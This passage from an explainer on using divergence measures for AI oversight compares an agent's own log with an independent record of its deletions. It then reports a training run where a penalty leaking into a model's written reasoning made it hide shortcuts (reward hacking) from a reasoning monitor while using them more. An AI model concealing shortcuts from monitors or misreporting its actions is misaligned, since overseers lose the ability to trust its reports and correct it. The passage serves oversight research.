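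Independent records also make the divergences useful again. If the agent's log shows no deletions and the provider's list shows deletions in 1% of tasks, the TV between the two is 0.01, and the overseer can use the methods for finite samples to estimate how certain that difference is. The overseer should match the two sources task by task as well as comparing totals. If the log also showed deletions in 1% of tasks, but in all the wrong ones, the TV would be zero even though the two sources disagreed about 2% of the tasks.

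### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and overseers often use another model to check that text for signs of trouble. The AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

Google has documented a case in which training changed the written reasoning without fixing the behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, meaning ways to get a high score without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning too. Google's full *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of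 any production model. Over the course of training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose an overseer saw only the reasoning, and 40% of the texts mentioned a shortcut at the start and 16% at the end. The TV between the two sets of texts would be at least 0.24, so the overseer would know that something had changed. But a model that had really given up most of its shortcuts could have produced the same texts, and every divergence between the two models' reasoning would then be zero. Comparing the reasoning with trusted texts that never mention shortcuts would be misleading, because the model would appear to have improved. If the texts are sorted only by whether they mention a shortcut, the TV from the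 trusted set falls from 0.40 to 0.16, and KL with the trusted set as its first argument falls from 0.51 to 0.17.

Some solutions used shortcuts that the model didn't mention in its reasoning. If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start of training had become roughly 126 by the end. Silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell from 89 to 80. That decline of about 10% is far smaller than the 61% drop in related terms would suggest. The model may have used fewer or milder words for many of the shortcuts it still mentioned.

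Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant there, which supports the idea that the penalty caused the drop. This is one small experiment, and counting features associated with shortcuts is an imperfect way to measure them. The model also wrote the solutions, so unlike a storage provider's list, they aren't independent records. But a developer can run a program to test whether it does what the task required, and the result doesn't depend on how the model describes its work.
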